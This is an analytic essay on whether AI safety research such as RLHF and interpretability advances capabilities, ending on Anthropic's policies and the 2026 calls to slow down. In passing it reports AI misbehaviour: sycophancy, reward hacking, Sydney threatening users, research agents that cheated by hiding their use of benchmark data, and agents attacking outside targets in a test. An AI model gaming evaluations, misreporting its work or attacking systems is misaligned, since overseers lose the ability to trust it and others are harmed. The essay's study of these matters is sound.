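Christiano answers the charge of speeding up AI by arguing that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more important, he says, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it. Because safety researchers are few and are not trying to advance capabilities, he expects their side effects to be a small part of total progress. Like Sotala, he expects safety researchers to do most of their useful work on more advanced systems. He also makes a version of the overhang argument, that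 without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up, cancelling most of the benefit of the delay.

In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He calls them wild guesses, and they leave out any benefits of the work.

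Other critics worry that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, or train them with weak judges and have stronger judges check the results. He thinks this makes it easier to study how a system learns to mislead the people rating it. One commenter worries that RLHF turns a neutral predictor of text into something more like an agent with its own goals. Christiano replies that supervised fine-tuning also causes most of the changes the commenter has in mind.

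He takes more seriously the objection that training on human judgements can never produce a safe system. If that were true, most of the benefits he claims would not be real, but he does not think anyone has shown it. He regards it as an open question whether models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He also does not count all work on RLHF as safety research, and thinks each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

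### The $10 billion objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented on Christiano's post that he was baffled to read, just after ChatGPT's success, that RLHF mattered little commercially. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he saw as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

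Habryka also doubted that others would have done the same work anyway. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up RLHF, and he discounted it because much of its staff came from the same group at OpenAI. He recalled that Christiano had once considered an effect as large as ChatGPT's unlikely, because if a lack of RLHF were holding products back, people focused on capabilities would already be working on it.

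Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a great deal between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that RLHF had made only a modest difference to quality. He thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users instead of serving developers, that many people could easily try it, and that the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He expected the public to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations.

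### Whether supervised training would have been enough

There is some evidence about the last of these claims. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had received only supervised fine-tuning, and their contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. That is a bigger advantage than "nearly as well" suggests. But the supervised model had learned from a single set of written demonstrations, and a company without RLHF would probably have tried something better.

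OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and the earlier text-davinci-002 without one. Several commenters who had used both disagreed about how much better 003 was. One who worked with them most days found that the big improvement came with 002. Another had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Comparing the two models also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI seems to have trained 002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highly. Some people would call that RLHF and others would not.

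Habryka thought that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, settled the matter in early 2023. Sydney insulted and threatened users, and someone outside Microsoft guessed that it had been trained without RLHF. Habryka called the chatbot economically unviable. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Another suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones. If so, RLHF would matter a great deal to a large company worried about its reputation, even if it hardly changed the average quality of answers.

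John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, discussed whether it needed RLHF in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He didn't think one round of training on human-written answers would have been enough. Several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have come "pretty close", though this would have been "non-trivial". He also thought an earlier model with a chat interface would have come fairly close, but OpenAI had trained that model with reinforcement learning too. The interface could therefore explain much of ChatGPT's appeal even if RLHF was necessary.

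Schulman added that training for conversation improved the model itself. Contractors had found it hard to say what made a text completion helpful, but they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so they judged conversations more consistently. His account supports Christiano's view that companies could have managed without RLHF, but suggests this would have taken more work and perhaps more time than Christiano implied.

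### How to divide the credit

Some of the disagreement about money was a misunderstanding. Christiano had taken the $10 billion to be a large share of AI investment, but Habryka was counting a worldwide total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including internal spending at companies such as Google. On that count the increase was 2% to 5%, which seemed reasonable to Christiano. He then estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI closer by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made race dynamics much worse. He also worried that more companies had entered the field and that two giants with so much at stake would make regulation harder.

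These are guesses about facts, though nobody can rerun history to check them. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. The same share of Christiano's estimate would be about half a week to two weeks. Neither figure is directly comparable to the few days in Christiano's footnote, which is an estimate of one person's contribution that allows for what others would have done.

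People who agreed on every fact could still divide the credit differently. Christiano first objected that if ChatGPT deserved $10 billion of credit, then so did OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, GPT-3 and much else, until the credits added up to far more than the total. He later conceded that this was partly wrong, because when causes are independent, their variances add up, not the sizes of their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter imagined two founders who would never have started their company without each other. Each can truthfully claim to have made the whole company possible, so their claims add up to twice its value. Similarly, if ChatGPT needed both RLHF and an easy interface, each could be responsible for most of its success.

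People also judge the effect of RLHF against different alternatives. Habryka's figure suggests a comparison with a world in which the investment never came, while Christiano preferred to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so on Christiano's view ChatGPT may have brought the excitement forward by only about four months. But OpenAI had also used its reinforcement learning methods on the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, so a world with GPT-4 but no ChatGPT is not a world without RLHF. How far RLHF brought the excitement forward depends on when somebody else would have developed it. Christiano thought Schulman would have built something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and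 might have held back if Christiano had warned him about the commercial effects.

Replaceability also reduces the credit for any benefits. Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that the harm still has to be weighed against the good. This is right, but his defense then depends on the early years of RLHF having produced safety research that would otherwise have come later. He conceded that he had expected methods such as debate to start working with fairly small models and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not succeed until models had improved, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. Christiano considered this the most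 convincing argument against his work having had much impact.

### Human feedback in current training

RLHF is now one of several training stages. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from an online textbook on the method, describes a sequence that begins with ordinary training on text, followed by supervised fine-tuning. Training on human preferences comes next and makes the model's answers richer and more flexible. Then comes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by running the model's code against tests. A 2026 talk, RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says that RLHF made models easier to use when ChatGPT appeared, and lists better format, better style and a better product among the changes. This does not settle Habryka and Christiano's dispute, because the talk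 does not separate the effects of the training from those of the product.

Verifiable rewards address a weakness that OpenAI acknowledged when it released ChatGPT. The model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Human preferences were also biased. Trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough, so ChatGPT became wordy, and a model trained on approval can learn to flatter for much the same reason. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was often no shared preference to learn.

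A program can check a sum, but developers still need human judgement to tell whether advice to a grieving person was wise or whether a long report subtly misleads its reader. Christiano expected RLHF to run into trouble on such tasks. By July 2023, enough was known about RLHF's weaknesses for 32 researchers to write a survey of them, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). The survey gives some support to Christiano's argument that people study a method's failures more readily once the method exists.

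The newer stage also matters to someone deciding what to work on now. *Lecture 1* credits verifiable rewards, not human preferences, with gains that can carry over into more complex, agentic behaviour. If that is right, an engineer who improves preference training today probably adds less to the abilities that worry people than one who improves training on verifiable answers, though both may help a company sell its model.

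## Measuring whether safety research advances capabilities

Christiano and Habryka could only guess, after the fact, how much RLHF had advanced capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers measure such side effects in each project. They wrote that safety research should improve safety more than ordinary AI progress would have anyway, and that especially cautious researchers should try to avoid advancing capabilities at all.

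Hendrycks and Mazeika do not regard capability as bad in itself. A more intelligent model can avoid more failures, but it can also do more damage if it goes wrong or someone uses it maliciously, and intelligence doesn't make an agent honest or kind. A project that raises both safety and capability has an unclear effect on overall risk.

To apply the rule, a researcher measures how much a method improves a safety score and how much it changes a measure of general ability, such as accuracy at labelling photographs. One example is anomaly detection, in which a model recognises inputs unlike its training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without much changing accuracy, and those satisfy the rule.

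Truthfulness is a more doubtful goal because it includes accuracy, and raising accuracy is ordinary capabilities research. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty, and they advise safety researchers to work on the last two. Modelling what users prefer, as RLHF does, has a similar problem, because people who want help with summaries or code prefer a more capable assistant. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have models learn lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

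They also consider Sotala's point that some safety problems can't be studied without more advanced systems. They answer that many neglected problems don't require such systems, and that the rest of the field will supply new capabilities anyway. But the argument that others will do the work anyway can also support letting safety researchers do it. *Project Proposal*, a forum post about this trade-off, says its author had passed up ambitious capabilities projects and always saw someone else do them soon afterwards. If that is typical, a safety researcher who does such work adds little harm. The author mostly accepted this but worried that researchers believed it because they wanted to carry on with their work.

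*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a blog post aimed partly at capabilities researchers, recommends projects that advance both capabilities and alignment. It points out that such work can help companies launch products and can get alignment methods into frontier models. These are good reasons to expect companies to use the methods, but they don't show that the methods make models safer than added capability alone would.

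### One capability score and many safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, checked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. If they do not, a company can train a larger model, report a higher safety score and present ordinary progress as safety research, the practice the title refers to.

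The researchers took 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used results from 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models, which have not had the further training that makes a chatbot. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is

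capability score = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₁₂B₁₂

where each B is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, on which higher scores always meant safer. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two orders match, −100% if one reverses the other and around zero if they are unrelated. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

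| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Solves language puzzles chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that a model judge likes | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
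| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated text meant to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
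| WMDP, biology | Knows less that would help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Scores on many also correlated with the computing power used in training, and for TruthfulQA that correlation was 83.1%.

Benchmarks for the same goal could give very different results. More capable models knew more about ethics but did not behave better in the games. On calibration, the result depended on the formula. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while root-mean-square calibration error had only 20.1%. If a model is right a proportion p of the time when it states confidence c, its Brier score at that level of confidence is

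(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and a lower score is better. Only the term (p − c)² measures calibration. To take invented figures, a model that is right 70% of the time and always claims 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A model that is right 95% of the time but always claims 85% scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The Brier score favours the second model because it is more accurate, although its calibration is worse.

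Ren and colleagues also list familiar arguments for and against research in several of these areas, and find that the arguments predict the correlations poorly. They recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability.

### What a high correlation proves

These correlations can fail to show whether a safety improvement came from greater capability. In an invented example, five models have capability scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and they handle 40%, 50%, 55%, 70% and 80% of risky requests safely. The two rankings match, so the correlation is 100%. Two teams each take a copy of the middle model and raise its safety score from 55% to 67%. Team A leaves its capability at 0, while Team B gets the improvement by raising its capability to 0.8. Either way, the model still ranks third on both measures, so the correlation stays at 100%.

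A straight line between the original third and fourth models predicts a safety score of 55 + 0.8 × 15 = 67 at a capability of 0.8. Team B's model is therefore exactly as safe as its capability would predict, while Team A's is 12 points safer. The correlation shows that a score of 67% doesn't by itself prove that anyone did useful safety research, but distinguishing the two teams requires the before-and-after measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed.

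Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model constant when testing a safety method, but they worry that people stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers, which its creators meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind has reported them as evidence of safety. This is a good argument against using such scores in company announcements, but a weaker one against using the same questions in a controlled experiment.

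GPQA is a set of questions made hard so that researchers could study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. For example, they might test whether a non-expert can get the right answer from a model that knows more. A more capable model will answer more GPQA questions correctly by itself, but that is weak evidence about whether a particular method helps the non-expert.

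A correlation across models doesn't show what caused it either. Companies that spend the most on computing power may also spend the most on safety training, so their models could score well on both capability and safety benchmarks for separate reasons. Base models haven't had that safety training, yet TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among them. Differences in safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

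A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something people need. Spotting the faulty power line in Shah and colleagues' example probably takes a capable agent, but a burnt-out line is still harmful. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain and leave the ones that larger models will solve. That makes sense if developers keep making models more capable. But if capability restraint succeeded, some of the problems left to larger models would last much longer.

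A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since one that awarded points by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. The strongly negative result for weapons knowledge is also unsurprising, because models with more general knowledge tend to know more about weapons. The sycophancy result is more informative, because sycophancy got worse with capability among base models as well as chat models, which means training on human approval cannot be its only cause. These results come from models available by 2024, and Ren and colleagues advise rechecking the correlations whenever training methods change.

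### Induction heads and the publication question

Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Its effect on capabilities may also be too indirect for a before-and-after test.

Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" next. This research partly inspired H3, a language-model design introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022).

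Standard language models use attention, which compares each piece of a text with the others, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. H3 instead uses state space models, which carry forward a compressed record of what came before. Its computation grows roughly as n log n for a text of length n. Going from 1,000 pieces of text to 100,000 multiplies n² by 10,000 but n log n by only about 167, so H3 could process long texts with much less computation. A later design, Hyena, built on H3 and also drew on the induction heads research.

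The original research would have passed Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, because explaining how a model works doesn't change its scores. Any gain in capability came later, from other people. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked what safety researchers should do about this. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network in detail. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that the induction heads research had been a core motivation. But they thought that interpretability had otherwise caused very few advances, and that most progress had come from broad ideas plus trial and error.

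*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, gives interpretability more credit. It counts informal analysis as interpretability and says that sustained study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements in models. The post cites these improvements to defend the field's usefulness, but they are also capabilities externalities. The disagreement over the field's record is therefore partly about what counts as interpretability.

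Hobbhahn and Chan did not find the short list of advances from interpretability very reassuring. They suspected that interpretability had contributed little because it was not yet good enough, and that tools useful for alignment would be about equally useful for capabilities. They also thought that a few findings would account for most of the effect, so publishing five minor results without harm is little evidence about the risk of publishing a major one.

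Hobbhahn and Chan argued for publishing on the grounds that alignment probably needs many people, who must be able to see and criticise each other's work. Newcomers without connections depend on public papers, and academics need publications for their careers. As a compromise, they recommended that researchers first show potentially powerful findings to a small trusted group and publish the rest widely. They considered a fundamental insight into neural networks riskier to publish than a method for detecting a particular concept, which was in turn riskier than another example of a known mechanism.

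Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, and commenters on the post drew opposite conclusions from this. One thought that publishing therefore helps interpretability much more, relative to its size, than it helps capabilities. Another called Anthropic's research on the inner circuits of language models great but thought that publishing it had probably been harmful, because most of the attention and incentives favour capabilities. The effect of publishing a finding depends on whether capabilities researchers would soon have discovered it themselves. When there are more of them, someone is more likely to rediscover it quickly, but also more likely to put it to use once it is published.

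The commenters also disagreed about how interpretability will improve. One expected it to improve like ordinary software, through thousands of small changes by its users, and thought secrecy would prevent that. This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let everyone look inside their models. Another replied that understanding the parts may not help people understand an AGI built from them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, wanted a large community that shared findings internally but withheld them from everyone else. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he said he mostly wanted to keep the trade-off open for discussion.

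Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish, since most research that would be directly harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for a growing field and told beginners not to worry, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to advance capabilities. This advice is sensible for most researchers but less helpful for a major discovery, whose uses may become clear only after it has been published and can't be withdrawn.

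### Whether alignment helps malicious people

Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule treats a gain in safety without a gain in capability as good. The philosopher Inchul Yum questions this for alignment in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (2024), because of the risk of misuse.

Yum criticizes a proposal that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). A language agent uses a language model for most of its thinking and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences. People can state its goal directly instead of designing a reward that it might exploit. Researchers rewarded a simulated robot for raising the underside of a red brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it turned the red brick over instead. An agent that understood the instruction "stack the bricks" should avoid this mistake, and people could read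 its plan before it acted.

Yum accepts that this could make alignment easier, but it would also make it easier to align a system to harmful intentions, and criminals, terrorists and governments have strong incentives to try. He doubts that developers could restrict such agents to responsible users, since hackers steal software and untrustworthy people can pass checks. Users also find ways around built-in refusals. Yum thinks the harm would probably outweigh the benefits, because causing damage is easier than sustaining improvements, some damage is irreversible, and malicious users don't wait for regulators. He admits that this part of his argument is speculative.

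In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that malicious use is a serious risk and that there may be a difficult trade-off, but he objects that Yum makes the wrong comparison. Yum weighs good uses of AI, such as cancer detection, against bad ones, such as surveillance and cyberattacks, but most of these depend on progress that will happen whether or not anyone solves alignment. He should instead compare how much an alignment strategy changes the likelihood of each outcome. Yum also omits catastrophe caused by misaligned AI from his list, although preventing it is the main purpose of the strategy. To reach his conclusion, Yum would have to show that better alignment adds more expected harm from misuse than it removes from misalignment.

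Yum argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, for example by mistranslating a name, whereas a system aligned with a malicious person reliably attempts harm. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear a catastrophe have in mind advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended, not simple programs producing nonsense. He is right about the comparison, though neither philosopher estimates how much better alignment would change the risks of misuse and misalignment. His reply is also less persuasive to someone who thinks such agents are impossible. That person would have to compare the added misuse with the ordinary harms that better alignment could prevent.

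The trade-off may not apply to every method. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some approaches to alignment need not, in principle, increase the risk of misuse. Yum does not call for abandoning language agents, and concludes that people need separate tools against dangerous users and dangerous systems. Unlearning would help against dangerous users if researchers can make it work.

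## Anthropic, a frontier company founded over safety concerns

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and they were not confident that it would go well. Some of them had already done important capabilities work. They had developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and they had led the training of GPT-3. Their company planned to build frontier models and do safety research on them. Its Claude models now compete with the best from OpenAI and Google.

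### The founding argument

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives most of the company's reasoning, and Dario Amodei has since added to it. The argument can be written as five premises:

1. Some of the most serious dangers of AI appear only in large, highly capable models.
2. Researchers cannot study those dangers properly without full access to such models.
3. Full access costs so much that an organisation has to sell products to pay for it.
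4. A careful developer at the frontier can influence its rivals and the law.
5. The research and the influence do more good than the company does harm by making AI advance faster.

If all five claims are true, people who fear AI can do good by running a frontier company. The first four are empirical, although the claim about influence is hard to test because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. The fifth is partly empirical but also depends on values, such as how much extra risk of catastrophe someone would accept for earlier medical advances.

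In 2023, Anthropic wrote that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

The company also considered how its plan would work if safety turned out to be easy, hard or practically impossible. If it is easy, existing methods will mostly be enough and Anthropic will matter less. If it is hard, the company's research might prevent a catastrophe. If it is impossible, Anthropic said it would gather the evidence and help persuade the world to stop, which would mean arguing against its own product. Anthropic added that the impossible case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems existed.

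### Dangers that appear only in large models

Anthropic thought many of its most serious concerns might arise only in systems close to human level. It also said some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself by judging answers against written principles.

Amodei (2026) supports the first premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so slowing down then to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. His argument resembles Sotala's view that alignment research has to wait for the right kind of system.

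However, if the models of 2023 were of so little use for studying deception or cyberattacks, as this comparison implies, then Anthropic learned less about safety from building them than it had suggested at the time. The company could answer that it still uses methods it developed on those models, and that nobody could have joined the frontier in 2026 without earlier experience. The second answer may well be true, but it only supports continuing to build frontier models and doesn't show that the early ones were worth studying.

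### Research from inside and outside

An API lets customers send text to a model and receive its answers without seeing the model itself. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this access was not enough for interpretability, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and that such work required developing models internally.

A study from August 2026 is a good test of that claim, because Anthropic's own researchers took part. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could do a certain kind of alignment research by themselves. They built the agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten failures to correct in other models:

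- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a disguised harmful request
- prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy objective
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the model. The agents shared their scores and code before trying again. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

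The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that neglects one of them. Closed fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57, but their geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4.

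Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This is close to the before-and-after measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted, but it only detects drops in capability, so a method that made the model safer by making it more capable would have passed.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

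The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing their scores, though, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure, so the study provides little evidence about problems where people cannot tell whether a fix has worked. They had to exclude 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others had hidden their use of benchmark data.

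A university group could have done most of this work without anyone employed at Anthropic. The small models were open, so anyone can download and retrain them, and Opus 4.8 is a commercial product. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the hardware. A university group could also have run the week-long searches, which used open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

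In one smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. Developers of open models have published alignment training that used hundreds or thousands of times as many examples. The result is useful because it shows that so little training can work on a frontier model, and only the model's developer could have run the experiment. But the experiment covered only these ten failures, so it doesn't show that the model was aligned overall.

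Open models therefore weaken the second premise. Researchers can use them for interpretability work, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that an API doesn't allow, and many alignment failures already appear in them. Anthropic's interpretability research had early success with small language models. Owning a frontier model matters most for checking whether a method still works at the frontier, and for studying behaviour that weaker models don't have.

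Outsiders can also study a frontier model if its developer gives them access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR estimated the company's twofold speed-up from about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report from August and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider with only public information could not have discovered the understatement.

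The weakness of granted access is that the company can limit it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, so most of METR's best evidence is missing from its report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, but the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

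His reason is serious, since publishing the details could speed up the race. But the public then can't see the evidence and has to trust METR's judgement of it. A law could require every developer to admit evaluators, which would provide some of the benefits of access without safety-minded people having to build the models. Until then, it helps to have at least one developer willing to admit evaluators voluntarily, though METR has evaluated models for OpenAI and other companies too.

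### Products and promises

The third premise, about money, is largely missing from *Core views*. When a copy of Anthropic's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, one commenter asked why the company was releasing Claude, since this seemed only to intensify the arms race. The commenter thought Anthropic should say so if the purpose was to pay for safety research. Another doubted that Anthropic needed the money. A third wrote that Claude's limited release had come about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, Anthropic's biggest funder, and a month before Google invested $300 million.

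Anthropic's cost forecast supports the premise. The company expected the computation used for the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. Donations could hardly have kept up with that growth, but product sales and investment did. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In November the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

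So anyone who wants to own a frontier model probably needs products. But the money comes from customers who want better models and shareholders who want growth. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Investors are entitled to that warning, and it accurately describes the conflict between safety and commercial demands.

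People in the safety field have also argued over whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier. In 2023 the company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it widely, and begun deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Some people took statements like these, along with private conversations, to mean that Anthropic would stay slightly behind its rivals. They objected when it presented Claude 3 in March 2024 as better than competing models. Defenders replied that the company had never promised to stay behind.

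*Core views* contains no such promise and even warns against falling far behind. But a reader could reasonably have expected a company that held back its model in 2022 to keep following rather than lead. Whoever was right about the promise, Anthropic now competes for the lead, and people who supported it because they thought it would stay behind no longer have that reason to support it.

Anthropic's written promises also became weaker. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year, which is some evidence that a careful developer can influence its rivals, although governments were asking for such policies too.

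In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is consistent with the founding argument, because a company that stops alone loses its place at the frontier, along with the access and influence that were meant to justify its existence. But the new policy lets Anthropic continue when rivals are close, which is when race dynamics are strongest. A conditional promise also makes it harder for rivals to know whether Anthropic would match their restraint.

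The policy still contains important thresholds, including one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it already, according to a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When METR's assessment came out, McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

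### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 employees in the industry published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In August Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 12 September Amodei used the letter's phrase and called for the whole industry to slow down.

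His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets during a test. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would help where competition between companies makes this legally difficult. Third, democratic and authoritarian governments would try to coordinate with each other.

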